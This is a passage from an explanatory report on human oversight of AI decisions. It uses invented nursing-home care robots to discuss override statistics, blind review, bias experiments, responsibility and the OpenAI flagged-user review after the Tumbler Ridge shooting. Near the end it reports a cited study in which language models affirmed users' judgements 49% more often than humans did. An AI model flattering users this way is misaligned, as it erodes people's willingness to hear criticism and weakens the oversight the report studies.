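The test assumes that the refusals are independent. If one man asks every evening for the garden door to be opened and nurses reverse 40 of the refusals he receives, most of the gap comes from him. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison, counting each resident once.

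The analysis should also account for the number of comparisons. An analyst who compares 100 pairs of groups will find about five with a *z* above 2 or below −2 by chance. Requiring a *z* of about 3.5 in either direction keeps the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, and the language gap would still exceed that threshold.

The groups may also make different requests. If residents who speak other languages ask for calls abroad more often, and the robots handle those requests badly for everyone, the groups' overall override rates will differ even though their rates for each type of request are equal. Those residents still get worse service, but the engineers would need to fix how the robots handle calls abroad.

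Override rates also leave out how often the robots refuse requests. If the robots refuse one group twice as often as another, equal override rates mean twice as many overrides per request in that group, so the operator should compare refusal rates too.

### Harsher robots or more lenient reviewers

Even when chance and the mix of requests are ruled out, the gap has two possible explanations. The robots may more often wrongly refuse residents who speak other languages, or the reviewers may be more willing to reverse refusals for those residents. Both can produce the same override rates. The table assumes that reviewers catch 70% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 2% of correct ones, except in the last row, where they mistakenly reverse about 7%.

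| For each 1,000 refusals | Wrong refusals | Rightly reversed | Reversed by mistake | Total reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language speakers | 30 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Other residents, if the robots are harsher | 103 | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Other residents, if the reviewers are more lenient | 30 | 21 | 69 | 90 |

To tell the explanations apart, the operator can have new reviewers judge the cases again without knowing the resident's language, the robot's decision or the first verdict. Suppose these reviewers have a 70% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate for both groups, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewers'. If the robots are harsher, the new reviewers will agree with about 51 of the 90 overrides. If the first reviewers were more lenient, they will agree with about 16. Both may also contribute to the gap.

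The new reviewers should also judge a random sample of the refusals that the first reviewers upheld. If the robots are harsher, 9 of the 960 upheld refusals for majority-language speakers are wrong, compared with 31 of the 910 for residents who speak other languages.

This second review is worth doing even if the override rates are equal. Suppose 103 of 1,000 refusals for residents who speak other languages are wrong, but reviewers catch only about 21% of them. They would then reverse about 40, the same number as in the other group, so the log would show no difference.

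To hide a resident's language from the new reviewers, the operator should have a translator work from the original recording, because the robot's own transcript may contain the error that the reviewers need to find. Details such as a favourite dish can still reveal the language, so the operator can ask the reviewers to guess it for each resident. If they guess much better than chance, the review wasn't blind.

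In disputes about values, the second review can only show whether the first reviewers applied the written standard differently to the two groups.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Reviewers could plausibly bring their own preferences to overrides. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half in human resources and half in banking.

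The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used this data to train programs to predict who would do many sums or repay a lot. The "generic" programs used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. Their predictions strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality.

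Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Those in human resources chose whom to hire for the sums, and those in banking whom to lend to. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to receive advice from a fair program and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told the group with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen could show a plus beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female".

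The professionals followed the fair programs no more often than the discriminatory ones, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also rated the discriminatory programs as no less fair than the fair ones.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With a fair program, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. With a generic program, the professionals chose Italians less often, but the effect on gender bias is less clear. According to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the generic programs turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. According to the detailed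 results in the longer report, the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

The professionals' choices also reflected their own preferences, which they had stated before the task. The more someone favoured women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this link was about as strong with either type of program as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair programs partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. A review team's log would record such overrides as corrections.

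Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven. These participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They said they would follow a company's biased instructions even if they noticed the AI favoured certain people. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The finding about company interests comes from these few volunteers, not from the 1,411 people in the experiment.

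Participants in the experiment used advice to pick a winner, which differs from verification. Nobody asked them to look for discrimination or gave them a standard to apply, and they earned more if they picked well. The stakes were a few euros, and they could not talk to the applicants. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people treat a discriminatory system they rely on heavily, because the professionals followed all the programs so loosely.

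The professionals would have earned more by following either type of program. In banking, professionals who used the generic program chose applicants who repaid about 110 units on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid about 120. But the researchers did not test the programs on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overestimated how well the programs predict.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations document and monitor overrides and require people to explain them. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre adds that decision-makers should have access to data on their own performance and possible biases. A nurse who works with the care robots could receive a quarterly summary of her overrides by group, with margins of error and the team's average for comparison.

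### Recruiters who reduced a gap

Human involvement had a better result at Jobindex, a job portal. When a company advertises a job, Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can examine or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

They measured how likely a woman in the database was to be selected compared with a man. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

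| How Jobindex found the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the recommendations, then searched | 0.854 |

Among recruiters who examined the recommendations, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates they contacted from the software's list and 0.876 for those they then found themselves. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from their freedom to search beyond the list. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could only choose between the two people on the screen. A nurse who can only approve or reverse a refusal is similarly limited, and might do better if she could also propose an alternative.

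The recruiters' selections also became more balanced at each step, from the CVs they glanced at, to those they opened, to the people they contacted. This fits the idea that closer attention reduces bias, but the recruiters may also have been aiming for a mixed list.

Recruiters chose which jobs' recommendations to examine, partly by the job's difficulty and industry rather than at random, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The first row of the table is hypothetical, because Jobindex never let the software contact people by itself. The ratios compare all the women and men in the database, regardless of whether they were qualified for each job.

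Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so Jobindex could not have solved the problem by finding and retraining a few prejudiced recruiters. Hiding names and photos had not removed the gap either.

### Harsh mistakes that reviewers leave in place

Reviewers may also be less willing to correct a machine's mistakes in one direction than in the other. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each looked at a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system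 had given the mark.

When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were off from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the teachers' subject, region and experience, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

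A robot's wrongful refusal resembles the harsh mark. If nurses react like the teachers, they will correct a robot's wrongful refusals less often than a colleague's. Overrides would then understate how harsh the robots are, and a group that suffers most of the wrongful refusals would also suffer most of the uncorrected ones.

However, each teacher marked only one exercise, for a 50-cent donation to charity, and the correct mark was easy to work out. Real refusals are less clear-cut, which could make nurses defer more or think harder for themselves. The experiment also didn't compare groups of students. An operator can test its own team by labelling some past refusals as a colleague's and others as a robot's, then checking whether the nurses' hit rates differ.

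### Tracing the fault to the data

If blind reviewers confirm that the robots are harsher on residents who speak other languages, engineers can look for the cause by testing the robots with matched pairs of cases, like the Keller cases used to test reviewers. The two cases in each pair differ only in the resident's language. Suppose the software refuses only the other-language version in 24 of 500 pairs and only the majority-language version in 6. In the other 470 pairs, it makes the same decision for both versions. If language had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests.

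Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to cases that are similar but not identical. Their example is an invented university that uses a program to score applicants for a PhD. An employee who must check every score for unfairness faces a tedious and error-prone task, so they propose software that alerts her when similar applicants receive very different scores. The rule is

*d*_out(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(*d*_in(*i*, *i*′))

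Here *i* and *i*′ are two applicants and *P* is the scoring program. The left side measures how far apart their scores are, and *d*_in measures how different the applicants are. The function *f* gives the largest acceptable difference in scores for a given difference between applicants. Someone has to decide which differences count. At the garden door, the measure should include a resident's ability to walk but not her language.

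The method grew out of work on the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers could recognise the one official test and switch off exhaust cleaning the rest of the time. An operator should therefore vary its matched cases and not show them to the manufacturer in advance.

Engineers can then distinguish three common faults in the data:

| Fault | What points to it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Reviewers often note that the robot misheard or misread the resident | Add examples from that group, retrain a copy of the software and repeat the matched cases |
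| Prejudiced labels | The robot understands the request but judges it more harshly | Have new people label a sample of the training data without knowing the group |
| A stand-in variable | Changing only the language has no effect, but the robots still wrongly refuse that group more often | Change the suspected variable and leave everything else the same |

*Racial Bias in Facial Recognition*, a summary of a research project, reports the first two faults. Unbalanced data made the systems less accurate for under-represented racial groups, and the systems' errors reflected the prejudices of the people who labelled the images. The summary gives no figures, so it shows only that both faults can occur.

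A stand-in variable is information that indirectly brings group membership into a decision. Suppose the robots are more cautious when a resident's chart has no record of an interview about her habits, and staff hold those interviews only in the majority language. The robots will then refuse residents who don't speak that language more often, even though language itself is not a factor in the decision. Engineers can confirm this by adding an interview to the chart in a test and checking whether the refusal disappears. The homes can then fix the problem by hiring an interpreter.

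Deleting the sensitive information may not be enough to remove bias. The Joint Research Centre's fair programs did not receive gender or nationality, but they still used income and education, which can differ between men and women or between countries. The deletion also lowered the banking program's measured accuracy from 92% to 85%.

Showing people training data is a poor way to find its faults. In an experiment described in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), participants looked at data meant to teach an AI to recognise emotions. According to Penn State, all the happy faces in one version were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants did not notice the bias unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively. Participants instead relied on the AI's performance to judge whether it was biased. An operator should likewise start with differences in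 the robots' decisions, then search the data for a cause with the help of people from the affected group.

### Refusals that leave no outcome

Staff find out whether a resident would come back safely from the garden only when a nurse reverses the refusal and lets him go. In the example, the operator knows the outcome for the 90 residents whose refusals reviewers reversed, but not for the other 910. Even if 85 of the 90 had a pleasant walk, the operator can't conclude that most of the 910 would have, because the nurses presumably chose the refusals that looked safest to reverse.

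Jobindex has the same problem. Only people whom recruiters contact can say whether a job suits them, and 71% of them did not respond during the study. The company trained its software on this kind of feedback, so the software learned nothing about suitable women whom recruiters had never contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may also have learned the recruiters' bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

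For low-risk requests, the operator can fill the gap by granting a small random share of the requests that the robots refused. Suppose it grants 200 refused garden visits to majority-language speakers and 200 to other residents, all in mild weather and with a care assistant present. The assistants report a problem on 30 visits in the first group and 12 in the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It would suggest that the robots hold residents who speak other languages to a stricter standard, because the visits they refused to those residents were safer on average.

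Such a trial must exclude anyone whose doctor has restricted outings, and the operator should ask residents or their representatives for consent beforehand. It should never randomly grant requests that could cause serious harm. For those requests, a nurse can visit a sample of residents after the refusal and judge whether they could have gone out safely. The nurse's judgement is weaker evidence than an actual outcome, but collecting it puts nobody in danger.

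### Retraining on overrides

An operator that uses all of its thousands of overrides as training examples assumes that the nurse was right and the robot wrong every time. How much harm this does depends on which explanation of the gap is true. If the robots are harsher, 18 of the 90 overrides for residents who speak other languages are mistakes. If the reviewers are more lenient, 69 of the 90 are mistakes, and retraining will teach the robots to make them too.

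Approvals are no safer to use as training examples. If the robots are harsher, reviewers approve 31 of the 103 wrong refusals, and an engineer who treats every approval as correct will train the robots to repeat those errors.

Retraining can also make the prejudice it spreads harder to detect. Suppose the robots refuse wine to men and women equally often, and the same share of refusals is wrong for each group, but reviewers reverse 9% of refusals for men and 4% for women. Engineers retrain the robots on these overrides, and the robots begin to serve men in the cases where reviewers would have reversed a refusal. Reviewers now have fewer refusals to reverse for men, so the override rates move closer together. A manager who watches only those rates will think the problem has gone away, even though the robots have started to treat women worse than men.

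The operator should therefore retrain only on overrides that blind reviewers have confirmed. If the first reviewers were too lenient, about 16 of the 90 overrides would pass this check at the error rates used above, and only one or two of those would be mistakes. The check fails if the blind reviewers share the first reviewers' prejudice and can still tell which group a resident belongs to.

Engineers should also keep some matched cases out of the training data and test the system on them before and after each update. If the old version treated Mr and Mrs Keller alike, but the new version serves him wine and refuses her in the same circumstances, the operator should go back to the old version until the engineers find out which overrides caused the change.

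## Giving reviewers authority and settling who is responsible

Nurses can find a fault in a robot's decisions and still be unable to correct it. The robot has to carry out their overrides, and someone has to be able to make the manufacturer respond to a pattern of overrides so that later residents don't face the same fault.

Suppose a robot in the invented fleet refuses to take a resident to the taxi that should drive her to her sister's funeral. Her chart still shows a restriction on leaving the building, although her doctor lifted it a week ago. A nurse at the review desk has ten minutes left in her shift and 60 cases in her queue. She approves the refusal after ten seconds. The resident misses the funeral, and the family wants to know who is responsible.

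### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* names four conditions for effective oversight: enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector can check five things to see whether a review desk meets these conditions.

| What the reviewer needs | How its absence shows in practice |
|---|---|
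| Power to stop the action | The robot has already acted when the case arrives, or an override only sends a suggestion to a manager |
| Time | Nurses approve cases faster than anyone could read the chart, and faster still towards the end of a shift |
| Independent information | The nurses' written reasons repeat the robot's explanation, and nobody calls the home |
| Protection from reprisal | Overrides drop after a manager criticises a nurse for one, and nurses voice doubts at lunch that never reach the log |
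| A route to have the system changed or withdrawn | Nurses correct the same fault month after month, and nobody answers their reports |

An organisation chart won't show whether reviewers can intervene in practice. Wood and Rebera point out that a person in or on the loop may be unable to, for instance because high-frequency trading moves too fast for any human to step in. To test this, an inspector should enter an override during a supervised trial and time how long the robot takes to change course.

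Reviewers need both enough time and adequate information to make a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people a moral decision they cannot actually make, as when a self-driving car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. In the funeral case, more time with the same outdated chart would probably not have changed the nurse's verdict.

Reprisals against reviewers are often milder than dismissal. A nurse who overrides a refusal to let a resident go out will have to explain herself if he falls, but she will rarely be questioned for wrongly approving the refusal. The operator should therefore judge an override by what the nurse knew when she made it, and someone other than her line manager should decide whether she was careless.

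The operator can decide in advance when robots will lose the power to make certain decisions. For example, if blind reviewers confirm in one week five cases where robots wrongly refused to let someone leave a building, the robots could lose the power to refuse such requests until engineers find the cause. The person who can impose that restriction shouldn't work in sales.

### The responsibility gap

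In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. When an ordinary machine does harm, the person responsible is usually the operator, who may have ignored the manual, or the manufacturer, who may have designed it badly. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that when such a machine does harm, nobody may have had enough control to deserve the blame.

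The funeral case has no such gap, since the robot applied an outdated restriction that somebody should have deleted. There might be a gap if the chart were correct and the robot refused because it had learned from its examples to treat a crying person as confused. No engineer would have written that rule, and the nurse would have had no way to see it.

Even then, the manufacturer and the operator knew that a system trained on examples would learn some rules that nobody intended, and they still put 20,000 robots into nursing homes. They can be responsible for taking that risk, and for how well they tested the robots, even if they did not foresee this particular refusal. Matthias's argument is stronger if they tested thoroughly and still missed the error. In that case, the operator could apologise and pay compensation, but it would be hard to name anyone who had done wrong.

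Wood and Rebera value human involvement partly because people, unlike machines, can bear responsibility. Adding a nurse as a reviewer makes a named person formally responsible for every refusal. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on how much control she had.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

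In the funeral case, tracking failed when the doctor lifted the restriction and the robot's behaviour did not change. The nurse's approval could not fix this, because she had no more access to the doctor's reasons than the robot did.

Tracing is less clear. The nurse knew she was answerable for her verdicts, but may not have known that charts often lag a week behind doctors' decisions. The manager who set up the queue may have known about the lag, but thought of each refusal as the nurse's decision. If so, nobody both understood the lag and felt responsible for the refusals.

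A system can also meet both conditions without a reviewer, for example when a robot only enforces a wine limit that a resident and her doctor agreed on, and both understood that it would. An operator that wants meaningful control should therefore consider how charts, agreements and instructions reach the robots, as well as how the review team works.

The two conditions don't settle whose reasons the robot should track when people disagree. The resident wants to go to the funeral, her son may think it will upset her, and the operator wants no accidents. Someone still has to rank these reasons in the written standard.

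### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can protect a technical system by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

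The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash partly fits the pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but federal investigators had also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for failing to guard against inattentive drivers.

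People blame the last person to act partly because the harm becomes visible at that point. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to a military attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. People make moral decisions throughout, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. This is called the problem of many hands. When a log records only the nurse's click, responsibility seems easy to assign because the earlier decisions are missing.

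According to Chiodo and colleagues, giving a person more influence over a machine's work unavoidably makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the result. An operator that asks the nurse for a single verdict so that it is clear who signed off may be choosing the set-up most likely to make the nurse a scapegoat.

To find out whether the nurse in the funeral case was at fault or is being blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over, an inquiry has to establish why she took ten seconds.

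| What the inquiry finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| She had an empty queue and a note from the doctor on her screen, and did not read it | The nurse |
| Her queue allowed ten seconds per case | The manager who set the workload, and the operator |
| The home received the doctor's decision and did not update the chart | The home |
| The robots had often relied on outdated restrictions, and the manufacturer ignored the reports | The manufacturer |

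More than one row can apply to the same case. For example, a nurse who never reported that her queue was impossible to keep up with may share some responsibility with the manager, though less if the last nurse who complained lost her job.

### How overseers and the public assign blame

Software that narrows a reviewer's choices can weaken her sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. The participants then rated how responsible they felt.

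Overseers with a single option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Yet the drone was safest with the single option, because only that design improved people's decisions.

The study is less clear about whether people shift the blame to the machine. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ either, but the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

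Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people with several options still felt more responsible for it than people with one. A reviewer's sense of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to what she could have changed. The groups with more options had also made more mistakes in the earlier videos, which may explain part of the difference.

People given only one option could always reject it, but doing nothing would not save the drone, and they rejected it only about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. A nurse also has a pseudo-choice if they can reject a robot's refusal but cannot get anyone to walk the resident to the taxi.

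Outsiders also tend to blame the person. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. The robot and the nurse both made a mistake about the funeral, so the public might blame the robot and its maker too little.

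In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, they did not similarly hold the doctor less liable for rejecting the advice.

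Neither experiment involved a review desk or examined the role of the employer who sets a reviewer's workload. But if jurors think like these participants, a nurse who wants to avoid liability has good reason to agree with the robot whenever its decision looks ordinary. The operator can weaken that incentive by promising in the nurse's contract to cover any claim arising from a good-faith override.

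### Keeping reviewers independent

Reviewers who work for the operator may judge its robots leniently, much as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's workshops put their company's interests first. As a remedy, Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes treating the overseers of AI with the same distrust that democracies apply to officials. Democratic constitutions limit terms of office, require reasons for decisions and let courts overturn those decisions, in case some officials are incompetent or self-serving.

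For the care robots, that could mean appointing reviewers for a fixed term that the operator cannot shorten, having panels decide grave cases, publishing their reasons, and letting residents appeal to someone outside the company. Laux's argument is about design, so it doesn't establish how much these safeguards improve verdicts. The safeguards also cost money, and the people who hear appeals can fail in the same ways as the reviewers.

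Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends less on the link between a person and a machine than on relationships among people. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, Banks argues that professionals produce expertise by working with others rather than holding it as a fixed possession. Their ability to oversee AI therefore depends on their contact with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions.

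AI can reduce that contact. A professional who gets a confident answer from an AI has less reason to ask a colleague, and Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. People who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism. Contact with developers matters because it lets professionals help repair datasets and monitor models, which reviewers who see only single cases don't get to do. Banks's essay is an opinion piece and reports no test of these claims on a review team, but the funeral case shows why contact matters, since one call to the resident's own nurse would have revealed that the doctor had lifted the restriction.

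Laux's approach keeps reviewers at a distance from the people they check, while Banks wants closer contact between them. An operator can follow both if the people being checked can talk to the reviewers but have no power over them. For example, nurses at the review desk can talk to the robots' engineers every week, as long as the engineers' managers have no say in the nurses' pay, appraisals or contracts.

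Meta's Oversight Board is a well-known attempt to make reviewers independent. Since 2020, it has reviewed the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, and members serve three-year terms. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

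Users had submitted more than 1.1 million cases to the Board by the end of 2021, according to its first annual report. The Board had decided 20 and overturned Meta in 14. In 2023 it issued about 50 decisions and overturned Meta in roughly 90% of them, but by then it had begun to publish short rulings on cases where Meta had already admitted its mistake.

These rates show that the Board is willing to disagree with Meta, the company that pays for it. But the Board picks difficult and important cases, so it would also need to judge a random sample to estimate how often Meta is wrong.

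The Board also depends on Meta for information. In October 2021, the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review. Meta had not mentioned the programme when it asked the Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. The Board also had no power to stop Meta when, in January 2025, the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily.

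A board for the nursing homes could copy the separate funding, fixed terms and binding rulings. It would also need its own access to the robots' logs and the power to suspend a type of decision across the whole fleet. It would be too slow to help a resident whose taxi is waiting, so nurses should decide cases as they arise, while the board hears appeals and revises the standard.

### OpenAI's review of flagged users

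OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review team whose decisions can lead the company to notify the police. Software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence and flags some of them. Trained staff read the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A smaller number of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The referral to the police has a human in the loop, in the sense used for the care robots.

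In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia. Staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). They banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, police alleged that the account's owner, by then 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

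O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had considered referring the account but, from what they could see at the time, found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account.

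By this account, the software flagged the right person and people read what it had flagged, so the reviewers were not rubber-stamping. The company has in effect conceded that its written threshold was too high. Responsibility lies mainly with whoever set the threshold, and secondarily with the staff who applied it. The letter omits who made the final decision and whether any reviewer objected, and an outside inquiry would need to establish both.

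The reviewers also had less power to stop the user than it seemed. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. A ban protects other people very little if the user can evade it by registering again, and reviewers may no longer see what the user does next. O'Leary promised to improve detection of banned users who return and to establish direct contacts with the Canadian police.

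So far the blame has gone to OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the government of British Columbia has sued for failing to alert the police, according to The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED* (2026). A court will have to decide how much the company should have foreseen. The flagged chats look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how many people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

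A lower threshold also exposes more harmless people to the police. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people planning an attack. With a 70% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate, they would report seven of the ten, along with about 200 people who pose no threat.

Between July and September 2026, law enforcement agencies received over 200 referrals from OpenAI, which said that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The total could have come from a team whose referrals are nearly all mistakes, as in the invented example, or from one that is nearly always right.

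One case that OpenAI linked to in support concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo relays a report that OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, the investigators lacked information they needed to judge what he meant. The referral may still have saved the boy's life, but no public information settles whether the man was a real threat.

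The team's workload is another concern. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a small team with the authority to ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* depicts a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account after several such endings. This could spare reviewers some work, but ChatGPT would act before they do.

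Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI itself decides the appeal. Its policy mentions no appeal against a referral to the police, and no outside body that checks either decision. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to particular figures. Outsiders could judge the team only if the report included how many flagged accounts people examined, how many they referred to the police, what the police found, and how often a second reviewer reached the same verdict without knowing the first.
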